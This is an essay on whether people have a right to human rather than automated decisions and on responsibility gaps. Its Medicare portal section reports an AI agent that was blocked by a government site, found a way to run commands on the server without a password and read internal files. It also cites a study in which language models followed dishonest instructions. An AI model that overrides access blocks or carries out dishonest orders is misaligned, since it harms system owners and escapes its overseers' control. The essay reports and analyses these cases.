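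In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese argues that people should have a right to whichever decision is better, human or machine. If a machine does better in the respects that matter, he thinks that is at least a strong initial reason against a right to an inferior human decision. He also thinks some people may eventually demand a right to a machine's decision.

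The argument works in the same way whatever value a critic appeals to:

1. People want a human to decide because they expect some benefit from it, such as accuracy, fairness or respectful treatment.
2. A machine could, at least in principle, provide each of these benefits as well as a person could.
3. People therefore have a claim to the benefits, and no separate claim to a human.

The best defences of human decision-makers dispute the second premise, which would be false if there were some important benefit that a machine could not provide, however accurate it became. Each defence proposes such a benefit.

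### Respect

One proposal is that only a person can treat the decision subject with respect. Huq complains that people use the word "dignity" too loosely, and cites a survey that found five different meanings of it in the opinions of Supreme Court justices. He also thinks machines may do better on this count. A benefits claimant may find it humiliating to describe her failings to a powerful stranger, especially one who dislikes her or decides in a hurry, whereas a machine doesn't look down on her.

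That is a good reply to anyone who thinks officials generally treat people well, but a weaker one to the claim that respect requires recognition as an equal. An official who sneers at a claimant wrongs her because he could see her as an equal and doesn't. Software can't insult her in this way, but it can't recognise her as an equal either. If that recognition is valuable in itself, a machine's accuracy doesn't replace it.

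Still, it is hard to turn the value of recognition into a right. Most people would rather have a correct payment from a computer than a wrongful refusal from someone who took them seriously. An institution can also show respect in how it sets up its software, for instance by letting people correct their records and not making them wait months for an answer. The case for recognition is strongest when a decision judges the person herself, for example as dishonest or dangerous, and weak when it concerns whether a form is complete.

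### Judges who could be judged

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, one of the three scholars who wrote *Strange Loops*, and Stephen Henderson also propose that whoever judges should be someone who could be judged, a quality they call *role-reversibility*. A human judge may one day stand trial under the laws she applies, whereas a machine can't go to prison or lose its home.

One might want a human decision for two reasons. The first is that people who could face such decisions themselves may take more care in making them. If so, their decisions should be better, and a machine that made better ones still would remove this reason for wanting a human. The second reason is political. Citizens who submit to one another's judgement remain equals because each could be in the other's place, and they lose this relationship when they submit to something that bears none of the burdens it imposes. This reason does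 not depend on accuracy, so it would hold even if the machine were far more accurate.

In practice, the person deciding and the person judged often could not trade places. A well-paid judge is unlikely ever to claim disability benefit. In addition, the legislators who write a benefit rule and the officials who adopt the software are citizens subject to the law, so role-reversible people arguably made the decision earlier. A defender of role-reversibility would have to explain why the person applying the rule must be role-reversible as well. That is easiest for criminal punishment, where citizens condemn one of their own, and much harder for a bank that refuses a loan, because the applicant was never the bank's equal in the relevant sense.

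### Mercy and the individual case

Reuben Binns defends human judgement as a way to do individual justice, which means deciding each case on its own merits. His defence combines two claims, and one is much harder to sustain than the other when the machine is accurate.

One argument for a right to a human decision is that rules and models miss relevant facts. They often do, but those facts matter here because they would lead to a more correct decision, so a machine that was more accurate overall would have made up for the facts it missed. A person whose relevant fact was missed still has the same claim to correction as Catherine Taylor, but software that reads free text and has authority to depart from the rule might be able to provide that correction.

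The other claim is that someone should be able to show mercy by sparing a person a consequence that the rule correctly imposes. Huq objects that nobody is entitled to mercy, so the hope for it can't be the basis of a right. A prisoner can't demand mercy, but he might reasonably demand that somebody have the power to grant it and listen when he asks, just as a person with no right to a job can have a right to apply for it. Huq also notes that mercy can sometimes follow an algorithm's decision. The possibility of mercy is therefore a reason to keep a person at the end of the process, but not to have a person make the initial decision.

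Mercy seems to require someone who understands what a punishment will mean to the person receiving it and chooses to hold back. A programmer could make software reduce every tenth penalty, but that would be a lottery rather than mercy. Programming it to reduce penalties for people with young children would just make the rule more lenient.

Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi make a related argument about the emotional and moral side of judging people. They object to defences of automation that compare software with awful human decision-makers, because these underestimate what people can do. Emotion can help a judge notice things, such as whether an apology is sincere. Whether it does so reliably is an empirical question, and the bail judges who overreacted to shocking events give some reason for doubt. But emotion may also be part of the judgement itself. When a court condemns an assault,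 it sets a penalty and also expresses a community's anger and sorrow, which software doesn't feel. This point doesn't depend on accuracy, but it applies to few automated decisions, because most, such as penalties for late tax returns, don't need to express a community's feelings.

### Who should give the reasons

Decision-makers have a moral duty to give reasons, partly so that the person affected can check whether they got the facts right and learn what she could do differently. Many philosophers and lawyers also regard giving reasons as a form of respect, because it treats the person as someone who can assess a justification and respond to it.

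Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons. Courts decline to hear appeals without explanation, and legislatures rarely justify each statute to the people it affects. These examples show only that the duty to give reasons has limits, not that an agency may refuse someone an income without explanation. Huq also argues that machine decisions do rest on reasons, which people supplied earlier when they chose the data and the target. This confuses reasons for having a system with reasons for a decision. A claimant can learn why the agency built its software without learning why it refused her claim.

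Software can also give reasons specific to a case, and language models write them fluently. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) reports that Nevada planned to use one in unemployment benefit appeals. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes.

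Pasquale objects that the reasons in such a ruling would only imitate thought. A law clerk who drafts an opinion understands something of what losing an income is like, while a language model predicts the words that someone who understands this would use. In support, he cites the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider people's submissions on a sacred site before deciding whether to protect it. The minister relied on a summary, and the court held that he had to know what was in the submissions and apply his own mind to them, because otherwise he would be considering somebody else's view.

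This legal duty may not reflect a general moral one, since it came from a statute that gave the decision to the minister personally. Pasquale also accepts limits. He would let a computer issue a fine when a video shows a car passing a red light, or process a fishing licence, provided that people can appeal to a human. In another case, with more than 700 pages of submissions, he thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read every page.

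He is right that machine-written reasons, even good and accurate ones, would lack a person who has understood the hardship and is prepared to impose it. But the other purposes of reasons don't require an author with a mind. A claimant can check facts and prepare an appeal just as well from a truthful statement written by software. Above all, she needs the reasons to be true, and defenders of human decision-makers often claim that this is where humans have their greatest advantage.

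### Judges who don't know what they ought to do

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) denies that people have this advantage in the contexts where explanations matter most, and she also rejects the better-decision argument. She draws both conclusions from *normative uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. Someone might know that turning a runaway trolley will kill one person instead of five, and still not know whether to turn it.

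Someone who asks why a decision went against her may want to know what led to it or what justifies it. Cox calls an explanation *aligned* if the justification matches the real reasons. A judge who always rules against one ethnic group but writes sound opinions gives explanations that aren't aligned. Complex models raise the same problem, because it may be impossible to tell whether a justification matches the patterns that produced the output. Critics of automation conclude that people should make these decisions.

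Cox replies that even an honest, rational judge often can't give an aligned explanation. In her example, a woman called Turner sees a driverless car heading for a crowded junction and hacks into it to make it pull over. This saves a van full of students but injures a cyclist, Primo, who sues her. The judge thinks two theories of what a judge ought to do are equally likely to be right. Under the first, Primo wins because nobody may use another person's body merely as a means of saving others. Under the second, Turner wins because the need to protect the public is a complete defence. Each theory treats the opposite ruling as an obvious and serious mistake.

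When the probabilities and the stakes are equal, the judge can do no better than flip a coin. Suppose the coin favours Turner. If the judge writes that he flipped a coin because the case was hard, his ruling is wrong under both theories, because the answer is obvious under each. A judge who is trying to do what he ought to do will therefore give only the legal reasons for Turner's victory, which may be good reasons but didn't settle the case. Cox argues that the same often happens when the theories aren't equally likely and the judge uses a more sophisticated method than a coin.

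She doesn't blame judges for this, and she takes no position on whether machines can give aligned explanations. She concludes that if machines can't, that would not be a reason to prefer human judges, because human judges also fail to give them.

This applies more to courts than to benefits offices. An official who refuses a claim because a payslip is missing has no competing theories to reconcile and can truthfully say what she did. Cox answers that in easy cases the theories agree, so the official's explanation doesn't reveal which one she would follow in a hard case. But the explanation is still useful to the claimant, who can send in the payslip without knowing that.

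The other half of Cox's argument is against Huq and Coglianese. A right to a better decision is of little use if we don't know what "better" means. Designers usually respond by choosing the most plausible standard and building it into the machine, and Cox argues that this is irrational in two ways.

Suppose a designer thinks there is a 51% chance that the correct standard allows either ruling and a 49% chance that it requires a ruling for the claimant. A machine that follows only the more likely standard might rule against the claimant, at a 49% risk of doing wrong, even though ruling for her would have been acceptable under both standards.

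Second, standards can differ on how much a mistake matters. Suppose it is 90% likely that ruling for the claimant would be a minor mistake, and 10% likely that ruling against her would be a huge one. If the huge mistake is fifty times as bad, ruling for her has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and ruling against her has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5. The machine would still rule against her, because it applies only the more likely standard. Cox admits that such calculations are often impossible, since two moral theories may share no scale for comparing mistakes, and she offers no general solution.

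She suggests asking about the *scope of choice*, meaning how much to settle at once, instead of whether a human or a machine decides better. A driver must settle some things beforehand, such as not swerving for squirrels, because there is no time to deliberate on the road. A broad scope therefore suits self-driving cars. Courts exist partly to face hard cases, so a narrower scope may suit them better. It lets a judge respond to a feature of the case that makes her reconsider the standard itself.

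Cox thinks some machines might be suitable decision-makers, even in courts. Most machines commit their designers to a broad scope, but engineers are also working on systems that treat their own goals as uncertain and ask people questions. Employing people doesn't guarantee a narrow scope either. An agency that gives its staff a strict rulebook has also picked one standard for every case, as Australia's aged care system did when it took away the assessors' override. Her argument therefore supports discretion more directly than it supports human decision-makers. It also counts against Huq's suggestion that fixed code is a useful safeguard against arbitrary decisions, because the value of committing in advance depends on the standard chosen.

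### What people prefer

People often say they want a human to decide, but the evidence is mixed. Huq mentions a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, in which most American patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. This is weak evidence about automation, because virtual care can be a video call with a human doctor. In a study from the same year, Binns and colleagues reported that some people found it unfair in itself for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data.

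Other people prefer machines. Huq describes Woebot, an automated therapist with between one and two million users, some of whom found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. The Regulatory Review reports that eBay customers who used its automated process for settling disputes were more inclined to return than customers who had never had a dispute. But both groups chose these services, and neither risked losing an income or a home, so their experience is weak evidence of what a refused claimant would choose if she knew that the machine made fewer mistakes.

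Research on procedural justice gives a stronger reason to take preferences seriously. Tom Tyler and others found that people who feel officials have treated them fairly are more willing to obey the law, although later researchers have challenged this finding. If the finding is correct, a government has a practical reason to provide hearings that people trust. This doesn't establish a right to a human decision, since the reason would disappear if people came to trust machines more.

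A preference for human decisions isn't enough to justify a right to them, because a right imposes burdens on other people. Flint, Michigan, had been using a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city went back to human decisions and found such pipes at a far lower rate. Some residents got the procedure they wanted, but others presumably kept dangerous pipes for longer.

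Huq adds that preferences change, and that our children may think nothing of procedures that we find dehumanising. That is true, but it doesn't show that the procedures are harmless, because people can also get used to bad treatment. If there is a right to a human decision, people would still have it even if they stopped asking for one. Even if there is no such right, popular demand may be a good reason to offer people a choice. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* said, cautiously, that people should be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate".

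### A prisoner asks for parole

Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners, keeps 120 in prison who would not have reoffended, and releases 80 who do. A machine would make half as many mistakes of each kind. In practice the number of wrongful refusals would be very hard to establish, as it was for jailed defendants in the bail studies, but assume the figures are correct. The machine refuses parole to a man who says a person should have decided his case.

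According to the better-decision argument, he has no complaint about the missing board, because bringing it back would needlessly keep 60 more people in prison and release 40 more who would go on to offend. He could complain if his file contained a mistake, or if the agency had trained the model on bad data.

Some defences of human judgement fail here. Board members may be good at recognising remorse and may notice facts that the model lacks, but the figures already reflect any benefit from these abilities, and on those figures the board still made twice as many mistakes.

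The argument from role-reversibility still holds, since a machine can never be a prisoner. But insisting on it would keep sixty people in prison so that fellow citizens, rather than a machine, could refuse parole. It is hard to believe that those sixty owe this to the others, or that the man himself would want a human decision if he knew it made a wrongful refusal more likely.

The prison service could leave room for mercy by giving an official the power to release people whom the machine has refused, but not to detain anyone it would release. She might free a dying man whose risk of reoffending really is too high for parole. Even if she freed twenty prisoners and all of them reoffended, wrongful releases would rise only from 40 to 60, still below the board's 80. She could also listen to the man, and the hearing would be more than a show of respect because she could change the result.

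Cox's argument raises a different doubt, because the figures measure only how often decisions misjudge whether a prisoner will reoffend. Parole might also depend on whether he has served enough time for his crime, or on how far he has changed, and a legislature may be unsure how much weight to give each. A machine that halves the errors about reoffending could therefore make worse parole decisions overall, much as the hospital algorithm predicted costs accurately but did not account for patients' needs.

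If preventing crime is the only purpose of parole, the man has no right to have the board decide. He does have a claim to be told the true reasons and to have any mistake he can point out corrected, and he has a good case for being able to ask a person for mercy. If parole has other purposes, a low error rate in predicting crime can't justify leaving the decision to the machine, because nobody has yet shown that the machine is better than the board at deciding who should go free.

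## Who is responsible when no person made the decision?

Suppose the machine was wrong about the prisoner, and he spends two more years in prison as a result. If a parole board had made the mistake, he could name its members and ask for their reasons. Software can't feel guilt or be fired, and the people who built and run it can each say that they never considered his case. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, where someone seems answerable for a harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

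Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in a 2004 paper on machines that learn. His argument is roughly this:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what would happen.
2. When a system learns its behaviour from data, nobody has enough control over a particular output, and nobody knows enough to predict it.
3. Nobody is therefore to blame for that output.

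In *The Value of Responsibility Gaps in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) consider a government that has to choose between officials and an AI system to decide who qualifies for financial help. An official who wrongly refuses someone is responsible for the refusal. If a complex AI system makes the same mistake, perhaps no one is fully responsible, because the government could not have anticipated how the system would respond in every situation.

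The argument for a responsibility gap depends on the system being unpredictable, which limits the cases it covers. Anyone who approved Robodebt's income averaging could have worked out what it would do to a woman who had a job for half the year. Experts chose the scores in Australia's aged care tool. A responsibility gap is more plausible with learned models and AI agents.

### Control and knowledge

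The philosopher Trystan Goetze explains in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, how automation can prevent anyone from meeting the two conditions for blame, control and knowledge. No one controls a decision that a system makes without anyone's approval. If even specialists can't explain the system, no one could have known what it would decide.

The standard reply is *tracing*. A drunk driver may have no real control over his car when he crashes, but we still blame him because he had control earlier, when he chose to drink. Similarly, responsibility for a wrongful refusal may trace back to the people who chose to automate refusals.

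This is a good reply to the point about control. A manager who puts a system into use controls whether it runs and whether its refusals take effect at once, even though she doesn't control which claimants it refuses.

The manager can also know in advance roughly how many people the system will harm. Suppose tests show that 2% of its refusals are wrong, and the agency expects 50,000 refusals a year. The manager knows that about 1,000 people will wrongly lose their benefits. She doesn't know who they will be, just as someone who sells cars with faulty brakes doesn't know who will be hurt. When we decide whether to blame people for taking a risk, we normally ask whether the risk was reasonable and whether they took proper precautions, not whether they could foresee exactly whom they would harm.

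Sometimes an agency will have tested its system thoroughly, held refusals back long enough to check the doubtful ones, and still refused someone wrongly. Similarly, a patient can die under a careful surgeon without anyone thinking that somebody must be to blame. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, whom Mainz and colleagues cite, think that in every supposed responsibility gap, either the harm is nobody's fault or somebody is indirectly responsible.

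Mainz and colleagues answer that if the people who choose a procedure were always fully responsible for its results, it would be puzzling that so many philosophers believe in responsibility gaps. That is weak evidence, since many philosophers could be wrong. But the word "fully" points to a real difficulty. An official who refuses a claimant out of contempt does something seriously wrong, while a manager whose slightly undertested model refuses the same claimant has been a bit careless. Tracing usually leaves too little blame rather than none, because the person it finds is to blame for something much less serious than the claimant may feel was done to her.

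### Many hands

Responsibility for a drunk-driving crash is easy to trace because the driver made all the relevant choices in one evening, whereas an automated decision results from several people's choices over a longer period. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 300 people whose doctors' letters failed to upload. An engineer at the software provider programmed the system to treat a missing letter as a sign that no doctor supported the claim. A designer at the agency built a form that gave no warning when an upload failed. A manager stopped the weekly check of refusals to save money. Each can truthfully say that her own choice would have done little harm if the others had done better.

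Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), borrowing a phrase from political theory. According to Goetze, when contributions are spread this widely, it may be hard to assign anyone more than a small percentage of the responsibility.

But several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If two men push a car off a cliff together, each is to blame for the loss of the whole car. In the benefits case, unlike the car example, nobody knew what the combined effect would be, so it is more useful to ask whose job it was to find out. If somebody had that job and neglected it, she is to blame for more than a small percentage of the harm. If nobody had it, the people who ran the agency are to blame for deploying a system that no one was responsible for checking as a whole.

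When many people contribute to an automated decision, it can be hard to tell who is to blame, but an organisation has some control over how hard. It can record who approved what, and name someone in advance who answers for the complete system. A deployer that does neither shouldn't benefit from the resulting confusion. Individuals can also be to blame even when many people were involved. For example, the officials who ignored advice about whether Robodebt was legal are to blame for ignoring it.

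### Blame, answers and money

People who ask "who is responsible?" may want to know who deserves blame, who has to explain what happened and put it right, or who has to pay. These questions have different answers, and when one has no answer, the others still might.

Suppose a well-tested model wrongly rejects a woman's benefit claim and she loses her flat, though nobody was careless. There may be no one to blame, but the agency can still find out which record caused the error, tell her, restore her benefit and compensate her for the harm. Goetze recounts that Nissenbaum wanted the law to hold software developers *strictly liable*, meaning they would have to pay for harm their products cause even if they had done nothing wrong. Makers of hazardous materials can already be liable in this way. Strict liability doesn't require control over the particular output or knowledge of it, so Matthias's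 argument doesn't rule it out.

Even when someone is to blame or pays compensation, the person affected may not get an explanation. An agency that recklessly buys a model nobody understands is plainly to blame, but it may be unable to tell a claimant why the model rejected her claim. A company can pay a settlement without explaining the decision or admitting fault.

Goetze compares the duty to answer with a parent's responsibility for a child. A parent may not have controlled what the child did, and we wouldn't blame her as if she had done it herself, but we still expect her to apologise, explain and help clean up. Goetze thinks developers and deployers have the same sort of duty because their professional roles tie them closely to what their systems do. If they can't explain a system's decisions, they should replace the system.

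The comparison fits some of these people better than others. A parent normally has authority over her child, while a programmer who left the provider three years ago can't change the code. The duty to answer should fall mainly on whoever can correct the decision and change the system, usually the deployer. Replacing every system that nobody can explain may also go too far, since a deployer can truthfully describe how it tested an opaque model and how it will correct mistakes.

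Compensation and explanations don't entirely make up for having no one to blame. A rich company may treat compensation as a running cost. Blaming people tells them, and others in their position, that they shouldn't have acted as they did, and compensation doesn't necessarily convey that.

### Could a gap be a good thing?

Most writers on responsibility gaps want to close them. Mainz and colleagues argue that there is some reason to welcome the gaps, because being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer.

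Wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer partly because of its consequences, such as guilt, blame or dismissal. Drawing on the philosopher Victor Tadros, Mainz and colleagues argue that it also makes a person's life worse when it has no such consequences. Suppose your daughter Anna and another girl are both in hospital after a fight in which one attacked and the other only defended herself. You would hope that Anna was not the attacker, even if nobody would ever discover who was. They infer that wrongdoing is bad for the person who does it even if no one ever finds out.

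If the government's officials and software would make equally many mistakes of the same kinds, some people won't get money they are owed whichever it chooses. If it chooses officials, some of them will also have worse lives because they wrongly refused people money. Using software avoids this second harm, which gives the government a reason to prefer it. Mainz and colleagues do not claim that the reason is decisive.

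They consider the objection that automation also deprives officials of the good of deciding correctly, and reply that a wrong decision can matter more than a right one. Suppose a recruiter can either handle two applications correctly, or handle four, getting three right and rejecting the fourth candidate because of her race. If a right decision is worth +10 and a wrong one −10, both options score +20, but most of us would rather be the recruiter who handled two. The example relies heavily on racism, though. If an official misreads a payslip, it is much less clear that her mistake outweighs the good of the claims she got right.

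A more serious objection is that the claimant loses the same money under either arrangement, but with the software she also has nobody to hold to account. Other philosophers, including Christian List, worry that people could hide behind a system's decisions. A government that knew it would escape blame would have less reason to prevent mistakes, so the assumption that both options make the same number of mistakes might not stay true for long.

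A responsibility gap is also hard to create on purpose. If a government automates refusals partly so that nobody will be responsible for them, it has made a deliberate choice with a known effect on claimants, and responsibility for the refusals traces back to that choice. Mainz and colleagues set aside whether anyone can create a gap intentionally, but their advice to governments depends on the answer. The concern for officials is still reasonable, but an employer can address much of it by not punishing staff for honest mistakes, which leaves claimants someone to ask.

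### The nearest person takes the blame

One common proposal for closing a responsibility gap is to put a human in the loop who can then be responsible. But in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who works with an automated system may absorb the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the human here takes the damage and protects the system and the reputation of whoever built it.

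One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the plane into a stall. Pilot error was part of the explanation, but automation had also left pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and it returned control to them suddenly, after the airspeed sensors had failed.

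Benefits offices can do the same thing less visibly. The official who approves four hundred refusals a day has put her name on each one, so she is easy to identify when a refusal turns out to be wrong, even if her managers set the quota. Australia's aged care delegate, who has no choice about the result, is even more exposed to blame.

Unlike a responsibility gap, where nobody takes the blame, a moral crumple zone puts the blame on someone who deserves only part of it or none. This may be worse than a gap, because investigators tend to stop once they have found someone to blame. A human in the loop can fairly be blamed only to the extent that she had the time, information and authority to do better. Even then, the people who designed her job may deserve more of the blame.

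### Vague instructions and dishonesty

Delegating decisions to AI may tempt people to do things they wouldn't do themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025).

In the main task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine report for them. Depending on the version of the task, they instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing the data it would learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

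About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for the machine and 12% to 16% of those who only had to set a goal. The effect appeared whether participants had to use the machine or chose to.

Further studies used instructions in ordinary language. Participants didn't consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the language models carried out fully dishonest instructions about 60% to 95% of the time, compared with roughly 25% to 40% for human agents. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

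The stakes were small, and a dial with "profit" at one end may have seemed to encourage cheating. There is no evidence that officials would behave like online participants, and newer models may refuse more often than those in the study. Still, the pattern makes sense. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can let the machine lie and tell herself that she never asked it to, which she couldn't do if she had to write "report a six when the die shows a one".

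Deployers can't easily excuse a gap in responsibility by saying that no one knew how the system would reach its goal. Suppose a manager tells a system to "maximise recovered overpayments", and it begins accusing innocent people. She may truthfully say she didn't know how it would reach the target, but she chose an instruction that spared her from knowing. To avoid this, a deployer can require managers to list the methods the system may not use, and keep a record of who set the goal. Some employees would refuse a bad order, but a deployer should not count on the software to do so.

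### An agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. The agent acted without anyone approving its steps, though it wasn't deciding anyone's benefits. The public record is unusually clear about who later answered for what.

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained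 a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there saw the email about 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. The government told the public on 24 September.

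In its first public explanation, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend". It apologised five days later. At a parliamentary inquiry, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

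That last admission also reflects badly on the government, whose own systems had missed the intrusion for almost three months. The portal was old, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November his government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections", but outsiders can't check this because the government has not published the full report. So far, the government has asked OpenAI for more openness than it has shown about its own part.

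Nobody has faced charges. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law. That claim seems too strong, because Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, and Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked about it in November.

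The Irish Times column *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) argues that the agent acting by itself doesn't excuse OpenAI at all. Employees chose the assignment and the guardrails, so blaming the agent is like blaming a bullet for a shooting. But a bullet goes where someone aims it, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI aimed the agent at the portal. Loris Degioanni, the founder of a security company, gives a more accurate description in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*. He says people set an agent's goals and provide its tools, and the agent works out how to reach those goals. A closer comparison might be a man who chooses to let a strong dog off its lead in a busy street but doesn't choose whom it bites.

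OpenAI's statement that it didn't intend the break-in is relevant to a charge of deliberate hacking, but it doesn't settle whether the company was careless. That depends on what the staff knew in June about how such agents behave when a website blocks them. The company's better-known incident, in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, happened in July, so OpenAI couldn't have learned from it by then, though it would count against the company if something similar happened now.

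The delay is much easier to judge. From 12 August at the latest, people at OpenAI knew about the breach and could have reported it, but they waited four weeks. They met both of Matthias's conditions, so assigning fault doesn't require a theory about learning machines.

"The system acted autonomously" means that nobody had to approve the agent's next step. An investigator can still ask who arranged things that way, who gave the agent access to the open internet, and who was supposed to be watching, as with any other accident. The phrase is misleading when a company offers it instead of naming those people.

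One of the review's recommendations is that officials consider a criminal "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Under that wording, a prosecutor could focus on the company's precautions instead of looking for an employee who intended the harm. In the June incident, OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer of the agent. But if a benefits agency chose to run another company's agent without supervision, an offence aimed only at developers would not cover the agency.

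## Is declining to decide itself a decision?

A "failure to prevent" offence would punish a company for something it didn't do. Public agencies can also harm people by not acting. An agency can leave a claim unanswered, let a wrong refusal go out when a supervisor could have stopped it, or keep a slow manual process when software would do better. Critics often reply that not deciding is itself a decision, which can mean at least three things:

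1. Not deciding has consequences. A claimant gets no money while her file sits in a drawer.
2. Not deciding can be chosen. An official may have put the file there on purpose.
3. Not deciding is as blameworthy as acting. An official who leaves the file in the drawer wrongs the claimant as much as one who refuses her claim.

A delay has consequences even when nobody chose it, as when a file slips behind a cabinet unnoticed. If a manager tells her staff to leave difficult files until the next budget year, she has chosen the delay, but it takes a further argument to show that the delay is as bad as a refusal.

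### James's forced options

Writing about religious faith in *The Will to Believe* (1896), the American philosopher William James gave the classic argument that not deciding can be a choice with consequences. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had claimed that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, so someone who lacks evidence about God should suspend judgement. James replied that suspending judgement isn't always a safe middle course.

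William James called a choice between two hypotheses an *option*. An option is *living* if both hypotheses have some appeal to the person choosing. It is *forced* if the person can't avoid choosing one or the other. Being told to go out either with an umbrella or without one isn't a forced option, because you can stay at home. Accepting a particular truth or going without it is forced, because there is no third possibility. An option is *momentous* if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the choice can't be reversed, as with an offer to join an expedition to the North Pole. When an option is living, forced and momentous, and evidence can't settle it, James thought that leaving the question open carries the same risk of losing the truth as answering yes or no. He compared this to a man who keeps putting off a proposal because he isn't perfectly sure about the woman, and so loses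 her as surely as if he had married someone else.

James was writing about belief, but he measured belief by a person's willingness to act, so it is fair to apply his argument to actions, though it is easy to apply it too widely. Princeton University's *The Will to Believe*, a set of course notes on the lecture, points out that "do X now or don't do X now" is always a forced option. An agency must either grant a claim today or not, but if it doesn't, it may still grant the claim tomorrow. What the claimant loses by waiting depends on the *default outcome*, which is what happens to her if no person or system decides.

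Suppose an agency takes four weeks too long to decide two cases, each involving a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. One woman has just applied and gets nothing until the agency decides. The delay leaves her A$1,000 short, and she may miss her rent even if the agency later pays the arrears. The other woman already receives the benefit, and her payments continue while the agency checks whether she still qualifies. The delay costs her nothing. The agency has decided to wait, but it has not yet decided her case and can still rule either way.

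James accepted that waiting is often right. Scientists, he thought, rarely have to make up their minds before the evidence comes in, but courts have to decide on the best evidence they can get at the time. A judge had told him that few cases are worth much time and that what matters is settling them on any acceptable principle. Benefits agencies are more like courts than laboratories, since a claimant without an income can't wait for perfect evidence. But she would have good reason to object if an official took the judge's advice and settled her case quickly just to be rid of it.

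James claimed a right to choose his own form of risk when his own stake was large enough. He didn't argue that hesitating is as blameworthy as acting, and he asked believers and sceptics to respect each other's choices. The Princeton notes observe that he never really considers the cases that mattered most to Clifford, in which other people's well-being depends on what someone believes. Clifford's example was a shipowner who persuades himself that an old ship is safe and sends it to sea full of emigrants. An agency that delays similarly risks somebody else's rent, so James's tolerance for people who hesitate doesn't excuse the agency.

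### Governments always have some policy

The best-known argument that a government's omissions are as serious as its acts comes from an article about the death penalty, *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2005). It drew on then-recent studies of deterrence, one of which estimated that each execution in the United States prevented about eighteen murders. Sunstein and Vermeule argued that if this was even roughly right, a government that refused to execute murderers might be doing a serious moral wrong, because it would be letting many more innocent people die. The evidence was disputed from the start, but their argument about omissions doesn't depend on it.

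Suppose officials can choose between two packages of policies against murder. Package A includes prison sentences and programmes to prevent reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. Officials who choose A have made a choice just as much as those who choose B, even if they do so by leaving an old law in place. Some policy on murder will be in force whatever they do, so they can't defend A by saying that they merely refrained from acting.

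Sunstein and Vermeule imagine a monarch who defines murder, sets the limits of self-defence and fixes the penalties. When her subjects kill one another, she claims to be as free as any ordinary person not to get involved. Her claim is absurd because her own rules affect how often they kill. A court that refuses to help a homeowner against a polluting factory is involved too, since it has in effect given the factory a right to pollute.

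Several reasons support judging individuals less harshly for what they fail to do than for what they do. People who injure others usually show a worse character than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would take away much of our freedom, and tracing the effects of everything that everybody leaves undone would be overwhelming. Sunstein and Vermeule think these reasons carry little weight for governments. For example, an official can't complain that citizens restrict her liberty when they ask her agency to protect them.

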